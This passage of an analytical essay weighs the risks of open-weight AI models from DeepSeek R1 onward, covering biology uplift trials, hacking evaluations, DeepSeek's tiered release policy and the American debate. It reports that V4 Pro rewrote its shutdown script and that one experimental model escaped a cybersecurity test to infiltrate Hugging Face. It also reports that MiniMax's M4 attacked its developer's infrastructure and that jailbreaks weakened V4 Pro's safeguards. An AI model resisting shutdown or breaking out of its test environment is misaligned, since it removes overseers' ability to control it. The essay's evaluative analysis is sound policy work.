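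The lack of a known case of serious harm involving R1's weights is consistent with people rarely using them for such harm, but also with people doing so on machines that nobody was monitoring.

### Could R1 have helped a novice make a virus?

A large laboratory trial provides better evidence than the misuse record, although it did not test R1. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

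Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Most experts had expected AI to help more, according to one of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026). OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialities, but access to the models did not make beginners competent laboratory workers.

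Most of the models in the trial were newer and stronger than R1, so if they gave novices so little help, R1 probably gave no more. This supports Amodei's statement that the models of early 2025 weren't dangerous in this way.

But the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. With so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

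There were also signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew and maintained a cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. More skilful users might have gained more, since 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

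The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, since participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. They were novices, and some people on AI safety forums replied that trained biologists are the greater worry because they already have the practical skills that the models couldn't supply.

AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. The novices with AI did substantially better, and sometimes outperformed experts. Together the two studies suggest that novices were held back mainly by a lack of practical skill, which a model does little to provide by answering their questions.

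AI has improved since then. By July 2026 agents could already choose and operate some of the specialised software that biologists use, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The forum, an association of AI developers, helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

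### Attacks on computer networks

The AI models most capable of hacking were closed models released more than a year after R1. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

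DeepSeek's models were well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's at hacking. NIST reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released fifteen months after R1, solved 32% of a set of hacking problems, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. If V4 Pro was this far behind at hacking, R1 can hardly have been very good at it.

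Open models have since gained much of this ability, but Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only in November 2026, so an open model with that level of ability has been available for about a month.

### An open model on the defending side

In the summer of 2026, an open-weight model helped a defender, although Seger and colleagues had expected open release to help attackers more than defenders. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, the company that ran the Open R1 project. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. Safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

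In this case, a closed model carried out the attack, and safety restrictions hindered the defenders. A company that serves a model to strangers can't easily tell whether someone who submits malicious code wants to use it or stop it. Defenders who have a model's weights can run it themselves without first convincing a company of their intentions.

However, Hugging Face needed only a good model that would examine the code, and an American company could have supplied one through a programme for defenders. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies run such programmes, but that academics who study attack methods find it much harder to get access. Closed models with good access programmes could therefore provide some of this benefit, as long as defenders arrange access before an attack.

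Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica made the futility argument to Hall. The Hugging Face incident strengthens that argument, because restrictions that fail to stop attackers can still hinder defenders.

### What an absence of disaster can show

Suppose that people use a certain model to cause an average of *λ* disasters a year, and that the public learns of a share *d* of them and which model was involved. If the disasters are independent of one another, the chance of hearing of none in *t* years is

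$$P(\text{no known disaster}) = e^{-\lambda d t}$$

For R1, *t* is about 1.9 years. People would notice almost any catastrophe, so we assume *d* is 1. The rates in the table are invented.

| Disasters per year | Chance of none in 1.9 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

The lack of a recorded disaster is strong evidence against the view that R1 would cause one every year, but few people held that view, so few have much to revise. Someone who began with even odds between one disaster a year and one every hundred years should now put the odds at about 13 to 87. Someone who began with even odds between one every ten years and one every hundred should move only to 46 to 54, although one rate is ten times the other.

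The record is even weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because *d*, the chance that a case is traced to the model, is tiny. If criminals used R1 in a hundred large frauds a year and investigators traced one in a thousand to the model, there would still be an 83% chance that no case was publicly known.

Nothing since January 2025 contradicts Ball's view that people could safely have R1. But Mowshowitz agreed with him that R1 was too weak for the worst uses, so the record is hardly useful for choosing between their policies. It is also very limited evidence about stronger open models, because *λ* depends on what a model can do, and most of this period passed before open models came close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack networks.

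Testing can provide evidence sooner than waiting for a disaster. The trial author writing for METR proposes running trials like the one in biology about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. But the author says this suits only releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening a closed model's safeguards when a trial finds a problem.

Anthropic has argued that whether open models pose more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". For open weights, that testing would have to finish before release. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

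## Did releases of this kind continue without limits?

When DeepSeek released R1, it said its goal was to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can) and publish it openly. The economist Tyler Cowen believed the company and asked how the Chinese Communist Party would respond. Mowshowitz thought the party was happy for a Chinese company to have a popular open model but would see giving away AGI differently, and he expected the government to intervene.

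The two forecasts were that DeepSeek would keep publishing stronger weights for as long as it could, and that the Chinese government would eventually stop it. Nearly two years later, the government has not publicly stopped any such release, and DeepSeek has written down its own limits.

### The releases kept coming

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. It added a V4-Flash model in July and an updated flagship on 13 August, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). By then other Chinese companies had stronger open models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 and then K3.1 Pro, and on 4 December Alibaba released a fairly small open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

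Several companies have now repeatedly released open-weight models, so R1 can no longer be explained, as it could in January 2025, as the work of one unusual company whose founder happened to like open software. But none of these companies has had AGI to publish, so nobody knows whether DeepSeek would carry out the last part of its plan and publish it.

### What Xi Jinping said, and what Beijing has left undecided

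In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that some observers ignored the rest of the speech when they concluded from this line that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

Openness was the first of Xi's four points. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. These terms are broader than they look in English, because Mandarin generally uses one word for safety and security, and "control" can mean more than keeping an AI system from going rogue. The phrase about open source predates the current dispute and goes back to a 2017 national plan, when nobody was publishing large language models. Webster concludes that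 the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

Webster also argues that officials could easily have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they can't have considered those models an unacceptable risk. This is probably right, though it assumes that officials in Beijing examined the models and decided to allow them. Governments also allow things because no ministry has taken charge of them.

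The Chinese government has good reasons to like open releases. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies have too few chips to serve every user while training their next models, and a downloaded model runs on someone else's chips. Cheap open models also undercut American companies, which may appeal to leaders who resent American export controls.

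Webster doubts that Beijing will change its mind about open models when they start to help dissidents, though people often guess that it will. Anyone trying to organise a revolt still has to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. The best models also need expensive hardware, and the weights themselves contain some political censorship. Webster thinks the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change Beijing's mind. In August the best Chinese models were still well behind American ones at hacking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed that gap, so the government has more reason to worry than it did in the summer.

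Mowshowitz's forecast has not come true, but he gave no deadline, and the models Beijing has allowed are far from the AGI he was discussing.

### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from its models. The company restated its commitment to open weights but for the first time described models whose weights it would not release.

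The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people or a few powerful ones
- loss of control, which 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, an article in the Beijing News, defines as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same four, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind as well as its own government.

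DeepSeek approves models for download separately from hosted use, so a model approved for its website and paid interface isn't automatically approved for open release (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They ask about inclination because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that also shows the tendency, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it must also test the model without the filters that run on its own servers.

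DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers. If *c* is the model's ability in one risk area, *O* that of the strongest open-weight model and *F* that of the leading closed models, the tiers are

$$\text{tier} = \begin{cases} \text{L1} & \text{if } c < O \\ \text{L2} & \text{if } O \le c < F \\ \text{L3} & \text{if } c \ge F \end{cases}$$

It does this for each area separately, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes, and ignores overall rankings. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would therefore be in L3 for cyberattacks.

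| Tier | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Analyse the model against red lines, apply safeguards, test it without filters, consider releasing it in stages, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Show through the red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record this in writing, and get the committee's approval |

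A red line is a level of risk DeepSeek has decided not to exceed. The company takes its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. The framework defines them by where people use the model, who might cause harm, and what abilities that would require.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) describes.

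On 4 December the Shanghai news site Guancha found that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and published before-and-after pictures of the page in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Later articles elsewhere described the policy as if it were in force and did not mention the removal. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy, is correcting it or published it too early. The removal alone is weak evidence that DeepSeek changed its mind, since in August it also deleted a notice about its new V4 Pro, a model it did release.

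### How much the tiers would restrict

The boundary between L1 and L2 moves whenever another company publishes a better model. For example, if the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test, a new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis, even though its hacking ability has not changed.

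This company rule applies the idea of marginal risk, and up to a point it makes sense. But it shares the weakness of the futility argument, because one company with lower standards can relax the requirements for everyone else. DeepSeek has a partial answer, because its risk estimates must include the cumulative effect of releases as well as the marginal one, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. It is not clear how DeepSeek would weigh the two.

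The L3 limit also moves, so as long as open models stay some months behind closed ones, few will reach it, however dangerous they become in absolute terms. In practice, most of the restriction will therefore come from the red-line analysis at L2. Outsiders can't predict how strict that analysis will be, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers. DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin, but it does promise to include a summary of the test results and its reasons for release in the document that accompanies each model.

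Testing a model without filters also doesn't cover what people can do by retraining it, a problem Seger and colleagues raised in 2023. Ideally, a test for open release would include a copy that someone has deliberately retrained to be harmful.

### Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek had an outside assessment of the August version of V4 Pro, which it had paid Concordia AI to carry out. Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia compared the model with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

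V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open models in every area. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people fix failed laboratory experiments. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason not to infer much practical help from biology test scores.

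The model's abilities were modest, but its safeguards were weak. When Concordia adapted its jailbreaks to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters restored 18 to 47 points, but a downloaded copy doesn't include them. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

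In the result that got the most attention, V4 Pro rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without filters and 12% with them. Concordia AI warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

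If DeepSeek accepted these comparisons, V4 Pro would be in L1 in all four areas. The company could then publish the model's weights after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis, despite the weak safeguards and the shutdown result. That may well be the right decision for this model, since stronger ones are already available, but it suggests that the policy would have made little difference in 2026.

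The tier also depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's report made V4 look competitive with the leading American models, but NIST found it weaker on several tests that DeepSeek had not included, including a hacking test and one that used unpublished programming problems. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to pick tests that make its models look strong. But a company that wants to publish a model has a reason to make it look weak when assigning its risk tier. DeepSeek says it will keep its testers organisationally separate from the people who manage releases, which should help, but the testers would still work for DeepSeek.

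### Which tier would R1 have been in?

As an illustration, the exercise below applies the December 2026 tiers to R1 as it was in January 2025. DeepSeek has not published any such classification. The open models R1 had to beat were V3 and Alibaba's QwQ preview. The closed model was o1, because OpenAI had announced o3 but outsiders could not yet use it.

| Risk area | Nearest evidence in DeepSeek's paper | Likely tier | Missing evaluation |
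|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Level with o1 at contest programming and repairing software | L2 or L3 | The same hacking tests on R1, V3 and o1 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1 | L2 | Weapons-related tasks, including practical ones |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Unknown | Persuasion experiments with R1 and its rivals |
| Loss of control | None | Unknown | Tests of self-copying, deception and resistance to shutdown |

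R1 was probably in L2 or higher in at least one area, because it reasoned much better than the open models before it. But programming contests and science questions are poor substitutes for tests of attacks and weapons. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on science questions and far behind it at hacking, so R1 could have matched o1 at programming but been far worse at breaking into networks. DeepSeek's paper contains no evidence about manipulation or loss of control.

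DeepSeek's own safety tests of R1 mainly checked whether it would answer, the second of the policy's three questions. At least some of the testing came too late to inform the decision to release R1, because DeepSeek compared it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1.

Even so, the policy would probably have allowed R1's release, though an honest red-line analysis might have delayed it. Amodei did not consider the models of early 2025 dangerous, and nothing learned since suggests that R1 was near any plausible red line. The policy is therefore close to Ball's 2025 recommendation to accept open models until they could do something truly dangerous, with the important addition of a fixed procedure for determining when they can.

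### What Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax did

Other Chinese companies have tried to leave dangerous skills out of their models. Tencent limited the cybersecurity data used to train its open model Hy4 to "defensive" material, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), the company left out instructions for building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but trained the model to find software flaws and help fix them. Two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, tested Hy4 before its release. Tencent (2026) launched the model on 4 November and planned to publish the weights and safety documents within days.

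If this works, it should be harder to undo than refusal training, because a downloader would have to teach the model the missing skill instead of just removing a refusal. But finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it, and the reasoning models that followed R1 showed that a few examples can be enough to bring out an ability in a strong base model. Tencent's own tests found no sign of increased hacking risk, but someone would have to deliberately retrain Hy4 to find out how durable the protection is.

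The Spanish news agency EFE (2026) reported on 16 November that Alibaba had also removed training data to make its new Qwen4-Max model less useful for cyberattacks while keeping its defensive functions. Qwen4-Max is closed, but that may not be a new sign of caution, because Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller models.

MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new model M4, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. The company's stated reason was that M4 broke some modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known weakness and, during testing, attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax plans to offer the restricted abilities to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. This resembles the staged release and special access that Seger and colleagues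 had proposed as alternatives to full openness, except that it excludes foreign researchers.

All of these measures are voluntary, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. For example, a company that holds back its best model may lose developers to a competitor that releases its own. A rule binding all companies would remove that disadvantage, and the Chinese government is better placed than any company to impose one.

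### The American argument in 2026

In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI, signed an open letter in support of open weights, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on. The letter's supporters argue that criminals will get such models regardless of the law, so honest people should have them for defence.

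Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", a position hardly anyone would dispute on its face. According to Alexander, the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year, and Anthropic did not say what should happen then. Its statement strongly suggests that it would oppose publishing them.

Parts of the Trump administration were hostile to open-weight models because the best ones came from China, and the accusations of distillation gave them another grievance. They stopped short of openly asking for a full ban. A ban would be hard to enforce, for the reason NTIA gave in 2024, and it would do nothing about the copies already on American computers. It would also hurt American companies that had built products on Chinese models, at least until they found replacements.

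Some defenders of open weights suspected the AI safety community of organising the opposition to them. Alexander, who belongs to that community, says most of its organisations have stayed neutral. Some organisations have proposed rules that would make open release impossible for sufficiently capable models, but they treat this as a side effect.

### Alexander's case for predicting harm without campaigning

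Alexander expects open weights to cause enough harm that governments will restrict them, but he argues against campaigning for a ban now. He thinks people are reluctant to make sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly, often too strongly, after the first small one. He therefore thinks campaigners should use their limited influence on dangers for which the first warning would come too late.

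He thinks an AI takeover would come without warning, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. But he expects crime with open models to give governments time to respond. If criminals use the models to hack companies, they will do billions of dollars in damage, and governments will act long before the internet collapses. He also argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that an AI model that makes them twice as deadly will come before one that makes them a thousand times as deadly. He thinks two deaths in an AI-assisted anthrax attack would be enough to cause a panic and a ban.

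He also thinks the takeover danger from open models in particular is limited, because aligned closed models could use their six-month lead to warn people and help them prepare. He sees open weights as one of the few ways for people to own the AI they depend on. So he would have the safety community tell the public, "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action," and save its influence for other causes. The community could still support good policies that happen to restrict open weights, as long as it admitted that they do.

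Alexander himself raises an objection about biological attacks. They are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt one during the period in which a model is only moderately helpful. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase in deadliness takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes *τ* years, and investigators trace *a* attacks a year to AI, the chance of getting no warning is

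$$P(\text{no warning}) = e^{-9a\tau}$$

With invented numbers:

| Time per doubling | AI-assisted attacks discovered per year | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 1% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 month | 2 | 22% |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 69% |

Alexander replies that better tools will also make attacks more frequent, which raises *a*, and that hacking will alarm governments first. The reply about hacking is stronger, because computer attacks happen constantly. But *a* counts only attacks that somebody traces to AI, and tracing them is hard with downloaded models.

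A second difficulty is that a ban after the first disaster would not recall any weights. Alexander's plan can still work if the models already in circulation cause only small disasters and the ban stops the ones that would cause large disasters. That assumes old weights don't become much more dangerous later, which is doubtful because Llama 3.1 405B gained strong reasoning nine months after its release. Alexander writes that people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. This is too strong, because developers did improve on R1's distilled versions, though not enough to overtake frontier models. An American ban would also not bind Chinese companies, which publish the best open models.

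The six months of warning depend on closed models being aligned and honest about the danger, and Alexander concedes that nobody yet knows how to align AI. But if the closed models are not aligned, open weights are not the main problem, which supports his view that the community should focus on alignment.

A panicked ban after an attack would also very likely be one of the unreasonable measures Mowshowitz feared in 2025. Alexander's best answer is that he expects the safety community to lose if it fights now, because the supporters of open weights are numerous and convinced, so the alternative is not a calm and well-designed law. R1 can't settle that judgment about American politics, but the list of companies on the open letter makes it believable. Even so, the community could prepare a reasonable law now, for use after a disaster, without using much of its influence to get it passed today.

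R1 has become a minor part of these arguments. Alexander bases his case on hacking, biology and the politics of disasters. Webster still cites R1 to explain why people began to expect a Chinese crackdown, and says its release showed how close China was and how much attention a start-up could win by publishing its weights. Mahmood cited it to Congress in April 2026 as a product of distillation. None of the three cites it as a model that was too dangerous to release.
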